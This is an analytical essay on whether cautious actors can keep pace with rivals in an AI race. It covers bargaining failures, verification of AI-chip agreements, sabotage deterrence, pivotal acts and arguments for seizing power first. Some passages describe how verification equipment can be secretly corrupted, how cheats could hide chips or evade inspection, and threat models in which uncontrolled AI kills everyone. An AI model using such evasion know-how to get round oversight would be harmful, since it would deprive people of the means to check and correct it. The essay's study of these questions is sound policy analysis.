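Suppose two equally strong actors are close to a war that would destroy everything with probability q. If the world survives, each is equally likely to win, and each values its own victory at 1. The value-confident actor thinks a future under its rival would be worthless. Yielding gives it 0 and fighting gives it (1 − q)/2, so it prefers to fight unless destruction is certain. The cautious actor thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, so it values the rival's victory at 0.5. Yielding gives it 0.5. Fighting gives it (1 − q) × 0.75, which is the chance of survival times the average value of winning and losing. It should yield whenever q is above one-third.

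A rival that can push the risk of ruin above a third wins without a fight, even though it is no stronger. The cautious actor cannot make the same threat, because the rival knows the cautious actor would rather yield. Yielding is reasonable by its own estimate, since at those odds a world under the rival is better than an even fight that might destroy everything. But each time this happens, value-confident actors gain ground. Their advantage shrinks if the cautious actor expects the rival's future to be bad whoever is right about values. If it values the rival's victory at 0.1, it will fight unless the risk of ruin is above about 82%.

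The incentive to be reckless also depends on how much of the future a group already has. If a group with 1% could double its share by using a technology with a 2% chance of killing everyone, its expected share would rise to 1.96%, so a group that cared only about its share would go ahead. A group with 99% could gain only the remaining 1%, so taking the same risk would lower its expected share to 98% at best. The majority therefore can't benefit from copying this strategy, although it might be able to restrain the minority by agreement or force. The minority need not be certain of its values to have this incentive, but certainty strengthens it, because an actor that considers every other future worthless sees no additional loss if the gamble destroys those futures too.

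Asymmetric persuasion is a problem because some values are easier to argue for than others, though actors who are certain of their values don't obviously have the advantage. A confident message may attract followers, but people can support keeping options open without giving up their own values, so that proposal can appeal to those who would reject any particular creed. Cautious actors are at more of a disadvantage as listeners, because reflecting well requires them to hear arguments from people who disagree with them. This gives a rival's AI system a chance to manipulate them, while a zealot can refuse to listen and lose nothing by its own standards.

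Persuasion is also where Christiano least expects deliberation to be separable from competition, because talking to other people is part of both. He suggests that Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. If they separate, each may return to find the other has become an adversary. If they stay in contact, each has a motive to become smarter faster to outmaneuver the other, which conflicts with the wish to take things slowly.

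Delegation to AI removes much of the advantage that Carlsmith sees in reflecting less, since the systems need not slow down while their owners think. But delegation does not help when the question is about the strategy itself. Suppose an AI system reports that the quickest way to grow is to run billions of digital workers who may be conscious and suffering. An owner who has decided that such workers do not matter can approve the plan at once. An owner who is unsure must immediately settle the difficult question of whether they matter or give up the growth. Certainty helps growth only when it favors the plan, since an owner certain that the workers matter would reject it. Still, the example shows that a cautious actor cannot postpone every question about values until it has finished gathering power.

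### Whether people who gather power go on reflecting

The plan also fails if cautious actors keep up with their rivals but then reflect badly or stop reflecting. Christiano worries about losing the check that competition currently places on foolishness. If gathering power were perfectly separated from deciding how to use it, nobody's share would depend on how well they thought. A community with terrible habits of reasoning could reach an insane conclusion and still have vast resources to spend on it, whereas today it would tend to lose ground to people with more accurate beliefs.

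Dai goes further and suggests that deliberation may have succeeded only because of competition. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he argues that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match Europe's living standards. He also thinks people hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty or status, so without competition these standards might drift as fashions in clothing do.

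Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily eliminate more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder failures. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would mostly not fix the harder failures. He saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding. Dai conceded that direct evidence was hard to find, but pointed to what he saw as severe backsliding in American politics, on both left and right. A few years of politics is weak evidence about what people would do with secure lives and plenty of time, so both estimates are only informed guesses.

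The gap between them still matters. If Dai is right, a cautious actor could match every rival and still waste more than half of what it had won. In the earlier example, an actor who chose today without reflecting could expect 0.5.

AI might help people reason better, but Dai doubts that it will help enough. In comments on the EA Forum, he argues that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and that most lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI will be good at gathering power for people before it is good at helping them decide how to use that power.

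Gathering power may also weaken the wish to reflect, much as Schmookler's tribes came to resemble the rivals they armed against. Carlsmith describes a similar process in which agents that start to value power for its own sake gain an advantage and so become more common. This could happen inside a cautious organisation, where managers who treat growth as the goal may get more done and win more promotions than those who keep asking what growth is for. Eventually, the people in charge may ignore any moral philosophers the organisation still employs.

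Christiano's separation is meant to prevent this by keeping people out of the contest. It protects Alice if her AI systems do all the competing and keep her original instructions. It does less for a company or government whose leaders won their positions by competing and must keep competing to hold them. Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith offers evidence of how strong this effect is. It is reasonable to expect some drift, but that does not show that drift must go far enough to end reflection.

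Someone who still wants to reflect may also be tempted to stop early. Most of the first 10% in Christiano's estimate comes from people using AI to lock in a poor view, which he calls one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He leans towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment, even if that is paternalistic. He thinks totalitarian governments account for only a small part of this risk, which implies that ordinary people in a free society could close off their own reflection too soon.

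### Whether others can trust an undecided power

To the people who have to live alongside it, a cautious actor that gathers power before deciding how to use it looks much like one that is hiding a plan. Both build factories, weapons and AI systems, and both say they are open-minded.

Leaving the use of power undecided makes it harder to gather, because power that can serve any purpose can also be used against neighbours. An actor certain of its values may sometimes be easier to deal with. If it wants only one territory, others can offer it a bargain or prepare to defend that territory. Neither an undecided actor nor its rivals know what it will want in twenty years. The rivals may therefore arm against it, or attack while it is still weak, even if its doubts are sincere.

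Christiano describes a related problem, in which Alice and Bob negotiate at a comfortable human pace while their AI systems compete at full speed. One of them may become vastly more powerful before they reach an agreement. Both would gladly have promised to treat each other with respect before they knew who would win, but the winner has much less to gain from that promise once the result is known. Christiano says he has no real answer, though he proposes some remedies he calls "pretty weird", such as having both avoid learning who is ahead until they have agreed.

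A cautious actor could accept limits on its power while leaving its aims open. For example, it might promise never to use its resources to take away other people's ability to choose for themselves. It would lose a little flexibility and keep most of what it wanted to preserve. But others would have to believe it would still keep its promise once it was strong enough to break it.

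## The reply that restraint can be made binding on everyone

A powerful actor's promise reassures its neighbours only if something would make the actor keep it. Some people think the answer to the selection argument is to create a way to enforce such promises. They accept that an actor who holds back alone will lose ground, but argue that if all the rivals hold back together, none falls behind.

Assadi thinks three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future, and two of them would do so by making restraint binding on everyone. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that almost nobody wants, and strong agreement among many actors could do the same without a ruler. The third condition, a strong advantage for defenders, would let communities safely ignore their rivals.

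To avoid an evolutionary future, humanity needs at least one of a world government, a strong agreement, or a strong defensive advantage. Suppose someone estimates an 80% chance of never getting a world government, a 70% chance of no strong agreement in that case, and a 60% chance of no strong defensive advantage without either. The chance of getting none of the three is then about 34%. Assadi treats this as the minimum chance of an evolutionary future, because a world government could exist and still allow competition to continue.

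A world government looks remote, and today's global bodies rely mostly on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps states with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it finds to be seeking weapons, but it cannot use force against them.

Agreement without a ruler is more common. Assadi borrows an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers policed the system themselves.

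It probably helped that a boat in the wrong spot is easy to see, and that a day of cheating gains only a day's catch. A contest over advanced AI may have neither feature, since much of the work can't be seen from outside and a large enough lead might be permanent.

### Why rivals miss bargains that both would prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible states ever fight. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would do each state damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 50 on average to the first state and 30 to the second. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war, yet states sometimes fight anyway. Fearon's question also applies to a dangerous race that every racer would rather avoid.

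One of the two main obstacles Fearon found is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan's forces were better than most Russians believed. Japan could not just announce this, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

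The other obstacle is the *commitment problem*, a failure to agree because a party cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate. In Fearon's model, no peaceful bargain is self-enforcing if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With the costs above, that threshold is 20 percentage points.

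A shift in power creates the same difficulty. Suppose two states are evenly matched today, but one will soon be certain to win any war. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 40. If it waits, its rival can take everything. The rising state would promise it 45 to avoid a war today, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. Fearon points out that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

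*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The essay gives a chance of over 50% that a country which alone develops superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises. Its rivals might gladly accept a share of the new wealth if they could count on getting it, but without a guarantee they have a reason to attack first.

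### Devices that could make promises believable

Inspection is the obvious remedy for private information, but inspectors may learn secrets that would help their side win a war. Cryptography might reduce this risk, because a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi's example is the United States, which would struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without exposing the weapons it would use. A zero-knowledge proof might someday make this possible. But a proof is only as reliable as the measurements it uses, so somebody still has to check that the sensors are accurate and attached to the right machines.

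To address the commitment problem, Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining a climate treaty deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated. Assadi thinks peace treaties could use the same method. It works only if the deposit is worth more than what a country could gain by cheating, so it would fail where cheating could bring permanent control of the world, because no government owns anything worth more than that.

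Rivals might instead jointly build machines that enforce their agreement automatically, an idea Assadi takes from Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. The Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, shows how hard that is. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on an imaginary treaty under which software would check whether an object was a nuclear warhead by comparing it with a trusted sample. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data the software compared, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass. A state using it could have taken credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

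Restraint can also be conditional. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), suggests that the United States could pledge to cap the new electricity generation it builds each year, and China could follow. Each would keep to its limit as long as the other did. Some promises could take effect only once they matter. For example, limits on claiming resources in space might begin when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

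This works for power stations because they are large and slow to build, so a country can respond before a rival that cheats has gained much. It works less well for software. MacAskill concedes that a country might speed up in secret, hoping to overtake its rival before being noticed, though he expects spies to find out in time. If he is wrong, the two countries are in the same position as the gunslingers.

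Actors could also agree on shares before anyone knows who will lead. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for anyone whose wants are limited. An actor that values the last galaxy as much as the first would value the two equally. But even that actor should take the deal if the contest might destroy the pie. A 10% risk of that would cut its chance of getting the whole pie from 80% to 72%.

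The winner must still keep its promise after it has won. The LessWrong essay suggests building AI systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others, so that the promise would no longer depend on the goodwill of whoever was in office. Other countries would want to inspect these systems before trusting them to refuse, and they would need to know that the owners could not retrain them.

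### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected, but gains nothing and suffers a penalty of 30 if it is caught. If d is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − d) − 30d, or 10 − 40d, which is negative when d is above 25%. In general, cheating has a negative expected value when the chance of detection is above G/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the penalty.

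A treaty can therefore work even if most cheats would escape. Weak detection methods are also more effective in combination. Six independent checks that each had a 5% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 26% chance.

If the stakes were much higher, so that successful cheating gained 1,000 while the penalty stayed at 30, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97% to deter it. Detection also has to come while others can still act, because a state that already dominates the world faces no penalty. The gain from cheating, G, depends on what the cheat believes. A government that could tolerate the future its rivals want would gain only moderately from shutting them out. One that considers every future but its own worthless would gain far more, so inspection that deters the first may not deter the second.

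### What inspectors can check now

Most work on verifying AI agreements focuses on computing power. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation, although the results would depend on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. The equipment could give more exact answers, but engineers have yet to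 build or stress-test much of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get round it until research advances substantially.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask where enforcement would fail first. They think states could already control chips in declared facilities, since inspectors could have a facility's power cut if they could not tell what it was doing. States could also track new chips, because only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, states could halt production.

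Hidden chips are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million untraced chips could fill a hundred sites of that size. Many owners of untraced chips are probably small companies with nothing to hide, but an inspector would have to find out which ones.

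The problem also gets worse as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, because a treaty then has to cover smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings.

Cloud companies' records offer a simpler check on customers who rent chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers estimate each customer's computing use by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, would perform about 10^24 operations. Providers would report the totals to the American government or to accredited auditors twice a year. They would also have to share information with each other, because a customer could hide a project by splitting the work among several providers. Reporting twice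 a year may also be too infrequent, since a three-month project could finish before anyone reported it.

Measuring how much computing someone has done does not show what it was for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would avoid part of the problem with jointly built machines. Other tools would still have to establish from the record whether the work matched what the operator declared and whether it broke the rules.

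Limits on research are harder to check than limits on large training projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a laboratory could test forbidden ideas on a small secret cluster, then apply the results on a large monitored one. Inspectors might look for unfamiliar methods or forbidden data in the large project, but techniques for proving which data trained a model are not yet ready to use.

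At present, governments could track new chips, watch the largest sites, question staff and cut the power. They could enforce a ban on very large projects more easily than a rule about what such projects may do. Either rule might still fail to achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that proving a project stayed below some number of operations does not prove that the resulting system is safe.

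### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on inspections may still restrain one another with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, starting with covert tampering and escalating to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. Such a threat requires no trust and might restrain a rival that wants nothing the others could offer.

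*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can damage it. Critics doubt both conditions. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as an example of a line that a state must not cross. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line leaves very little time to respond. Automation also increases gradually, so a state could cross the line without any single step looking like a violation. Threats are supposed to win inspection rights, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry them out. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

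Sabotage may also only slow a project down, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged system. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert tampering, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

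Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made perhaps the most damaging objection, which is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. In the formula above, this makes the penalty L close to zero, so the threat of sabotage won't deter a state from trying unless the sabotage is almost certain to succeed.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose less alarming methods. Its refusal to negotiate would also warn everyone else. They say that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be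 to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a secret research programme may not be immediately obvious, as a blackout is.

Researchers also disagree about whether the threats are necessary. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

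MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which rivals can see and count. That would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also make deterrence and inspection work together, since a government's inspectors could watch the same sites it would threaten. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr proposes relying less on threats and more on mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience.

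### Rivals who will not bargain

Bargaining requires that each side want something the other can give. An actor with power-maximising values might accept a border, because war would use up its resources too, but it might not accept a limit on growth inside that border. Its neighbours would then face a rival that grows stronger every year, and they would be tempted to attack early, like Fearon's declining state.

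Sacred values cause a different difficulty. Fearon considered a third obstacle to bargains, disputes over something the two sides cannot divide, such as a throne. He found it less convincing than the others because rivals can usually offer compensation or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems. Drawing lots at the same odds as a war would spare both sides the damage of fighting, but the loser could still go to war afterwards.

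Both arguments assume that people are willing to take the money or accept the draw. Someone who believes that a holy place is beyond price may take the offer as an insult, and someone who believes that God requires a single faith for all humanity is unlikely to toss a coin for it. But a sect that only wants to practise its creed undisturbed has good reason to sign an agreement, even if it is certain that the creed is true. No agreement can satisfy actors whose values require them to control everyone else. The others would have to contain them by force, preferably before they became strong.

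### The danger of the enforcer

As Hanson warned, an organisation strong enough to contain every such actor could also impose its own values permanently. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state would have no neighbours to show that a better life was possible and no competitors to fall behind. It could refuse all change, and Caplan thinks "stagnation could easily increase stability".

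This could happen without anyone setting out to create a world state. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a company, country or international project that controls superintelligence and has to decide whom the system obeys. The obvious answer is its own governing board. If such systems soon did nearly all economic work, the board would in effect govern the world. MacAskill therefore prefers arrangements that divide power, such as a coalition of democracies or several companies within the leading country.

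Baker and colleagues warn that inspection could expose secrets and centralise power, especially if the devices that monitor chips can also switch them off. They suggest overseeing only very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any use of force against a violator. But if a few hundred chips eventually become enough to do something dangerous, inspectors will have to watch far more people to enforce the same rule, which could lead to near-total surveillance.

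MacAskill also recommends that new institutions expire unless their members renew them. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, began this way. Its members signed interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

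Expiry dates keep options open but weaken the promise of restraint. As the date approaches, each member has a reason to prepare for the race that might follow, and to start before the others do. A permanent treaty enforced by machines would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because nobody could correct the treaty's mistakes. Cautious actors need an agreement that the members can change together but that no member can leave on its own. Constitutions that are hard to amend are a familiar attempt at this, though they also let a minority block changes that most people want.

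### What would show that agreements can hold

Governments can test whether a treaty could work before they sign one. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teams", groups that try to defeat a safeguard to test it. One country could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, or run a forbidden project on a monitored cluster, and let inspectors from another country look for it. After enough trials, both countries would know roughly how often inspectors catch cheating and how long it takes them. If inspectors usually missed the hidden cluster, a treaty could not enforce a limit below 5,000 chips. If they usually found it within a month, the treaty would deter any cheating that needed a year to produce much advantage.

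The time a cheat needs to gain an advantage matters as much as the detection rate. Governments could estimate it by measuring how quickly a lead in AI turns into economic or military strength. If that takes years, rivals can punish cheating and keep cooperating, but even good inspectors may be too late if it takes only weeks.

Jointly built equipment needs a harsher version of the Underhanded C Contest, in which engineers from rival governments try to corrupt the actual devices. A few successful attacks would be useful because the designers could fix the flaws they exposed. If attacks kept succeeding after each repair, that would suggest that neither side should rely on the devices.

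The best evidence that restraint can be made binding would be an agreement that its members keep even when they could profit from breaking it. Past arms treaties offer some cases, but many treaties last only because nobody wants to do what they forbid. It will take longer to learn whether an inspectorate will give up its powers on the agreed date, because nobody can know that until it has held powers it might want to keep.

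## The argument that caution requires seizing power first

People who expect agreements to fail can draw a harsher conclusion from the selection argument. If somebody is going to end up controlling the future, they reason, it had better be somebody who would leave it open. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Sooner or later, one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The other likely winners would fix their own values permanently or cause a catastrophe.
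3. A cautious actor has a chance to win first, but only briefly.
4. If it won, it would keep important choices open.
5. It should therefore take control now.

Under this argument, the cautious actor must stop its rivals from competing, not just gather flexible influence. It gives up restraint in its methods to preserve restraint about values. Hardly anyone has defended the whole argument in this form. Those who come closest accept different parts of it, and some would reject the word "seizure".

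### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that war would be almost certain once both countries had them, and that it might end civilisation. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept international government, even at the risk of war, and predicted that the Soviet Union would then give in. In 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School in London that the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. He later denied recommending war. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had favoured threatening it, and said that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

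John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and design the first atomic bombs, was blunter than Russell. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him asking why anyone who would bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow would not do it today. Russell hoped that a threat would make war unnecessary and lead to a world authority. Von Neumann thought war was coming anyway, so delay would only help the enemy. Both argued for *preventive* action against a threat that may grow later, rather than *preemptive* action against an attack that is about to come.

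The monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing quickly into western Europe.

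President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and what followed was not on Russell's list of outcomes. The two nuclear powers threatened each other for four decades without going to war, until one of them collapsed. This counts against Russell's near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be about 46%. Even at 3% a year, it would be about 10%.

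### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applies a version of the argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He worries mainly that an AI nobody can control will kill everyone, and only secondarily about who rules. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader builds only a weak and harmless system, somebody else builds a dangerous one a few months later. If the large developers all hold back, they gain time, but smaller groups catch up as chips and methods improve. He concludes that the first developer with a controllable AGI must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an uncontrolled one.

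Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, using tiny machines that seek them out. He says he does not advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power the task would take. He thinks anything weak enough to be safe would be too weak for the task.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* points out that the original definition was broader, covering any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Copying human researchers onto computers to do decades of unhurried work on alignment would qualify, and it would not require attacking anyone. Delaying AGI by a few years would not qualify unless somebody had a plan for using the time. So a pivotal act need not be a seizure of power. But a group that could destroy every advanced chip on Earth would also have the power to dictate terms to every government, even if it did not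 want that power. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt instead.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well before China because he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently. In *The free world must prevail* (2024), he compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Whether a lead in AI can become dominance is an open question.

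Aschenbrenner favours democracies out of caution. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors to reveal them. He also argues that a large lead would leave time for safety work. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe, but with a two-month lead it would probably rush. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous technology.

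Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in 2024. His plan, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), was for an "entente" of democracies to gain a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage in AI. The entente would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

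Amodei pays more attention to the danger from his own side in his later essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat and democracies with advanced AI second, and he also lists AI companies. He would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he describes a coalition whose members keep full authority over their own affairs and admit any country that meets their standards. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

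Aschenbrenner and Amodei want this lead to be so large that rivals will accept the coalition's terms, and neither proposes attacking anyone to gain it. But to a government outside the coalition, hostile states are still seeking military superiority and withholding technology to contain its country.

### Rivals who reason the same way

Any group can make this argument for itself. Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own side should build it first. If several groups reason this way, each becomes a threat to the others.

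Suppose two rivals each value a lasting peace at 90, striking first at 60 and being struck at 10. Waiting is better for each if it thinks the chance of the other striking is below 37.5%. If one rival announces that cautious actors must take control before it is too late, and this pushes the other's estimate above 37.5%, striking first becomes the better choice for the other, even though both would prefer peace.

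Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes, because countries that are behind will have limited time to disable the leader's computers. His plan to offer China a deal once it is clearly losing does not remove this danger, since China would have the most reason to attack shortly before the offer. The plan also faces the commitment problem, because China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promises after winning.

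He cites nuclear weapons as the precedent for a leader that imposes safety rules. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, during its nuclear monopoly. The Americans would have given up their bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy, and the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, almost two decades after the monopoly ended, and the two rivals negotiated it together.

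*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that presenting AI as a struggle for national security helps to bring that struggle about. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch similarly argues that a laboratory does harm merely by planning to shut down its competitors by force. The competitors may hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to get ahead. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and such people may not trust one another. If the laboratory ever gets the power it wants, it will be under pressure to use that power before anyone can interfere.

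Critch also denies that the leading developer has to do the job itself. He argues that it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could help regulate the technology. Defenders of pivotal acts find this too hopeful. One commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", since a developer that worries about extinction may have no way to make the United Nations care. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Critch's essay, another objected that Critch had not shown that the difficulties he raises about pivotal acts are worse than those of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that nobody can judge a pivotal act apart from the fear and panic that the intention to carry it out causes beforehand.

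He is right that the defenders left out a drawback, but he did not show that it outweighs the danger they want to prevent. Events since then partly support him. Amodei reports that policymakers became more willing to act after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revealed serious cybersecurity risks, but he also thinks their actions are at least a year behind the technology, which is roughly what the defenders feared.

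### The ethics of striking first

Writers on the ethics of war have long treated preventive attacks with more suspicion than preemptive ones. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first only if its enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel met this test in 1967, but that a state fails it if it attacks merely because its rival is growing stronger.

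David Luban, a philosopher of law, asks in *Preventive War* (2004) what would happen if every state followed a rule that permitted preventive war. Many pairs of rivals would have grounds to attack each other, and each would have to fear that the other was about to do so. He concludes that the rule would cause too many wars. He makes a narrow exception for a state threatened by an aggressive regime that has a record of violence and is building up its weapons.

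Under Walzer's test, building data centres does not give anyone grounds to attack a country. Someone who favours acting early could reply that, with AI, a better moment to act may never come. Amodei points out that a country might fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever clearly seeming appropriate. This is a serious problem for a test that relies on visible preparations, but an attacker has little evidence of preparations it cannot see. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have.

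### Five groups and one mistake

A mistaken seizure of power becomes more likely when several groups can each act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose seizing control would be a mistake, and each of five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it justified. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. With ten groups, it would be about 65%. The group that acts is also likely to be the one that most overestimated the case for acting.

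Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that groups in this position should defer to one another, for example by acting only if most of them agree. If at least three of the five had to agree, the chance of a mistaken seizure would fall from 41% to about 1%.

The same rule makes it easier to miss a seizure that is necessary. Suppose the danger is so unfamiliar that each group has only a 30% chance of recognising it. There is an 83% chance that at least one group would act alone, but only a 16% chance that at least three would agree. Yudkowsky thinks the world is in this situation, with most developers failing to recognise the danger. Deferring to others is therefore the better policy only if wrongly seizing power would be about as bad as wrongly holding back, or worse, and if most of the groups are competent judges. The groups' errors may also be related, because they read the same essays and watch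 the same rivals. Related errors would bring the 41% closer to 10%, but would also make a majority less reliable.

### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark objects to the argument for a democratic lead because the winner may not control what it has built. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it, and both sides would then lose, whoever finished first. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. A Western race to AGI would also virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and both sides would neglect safety to win.

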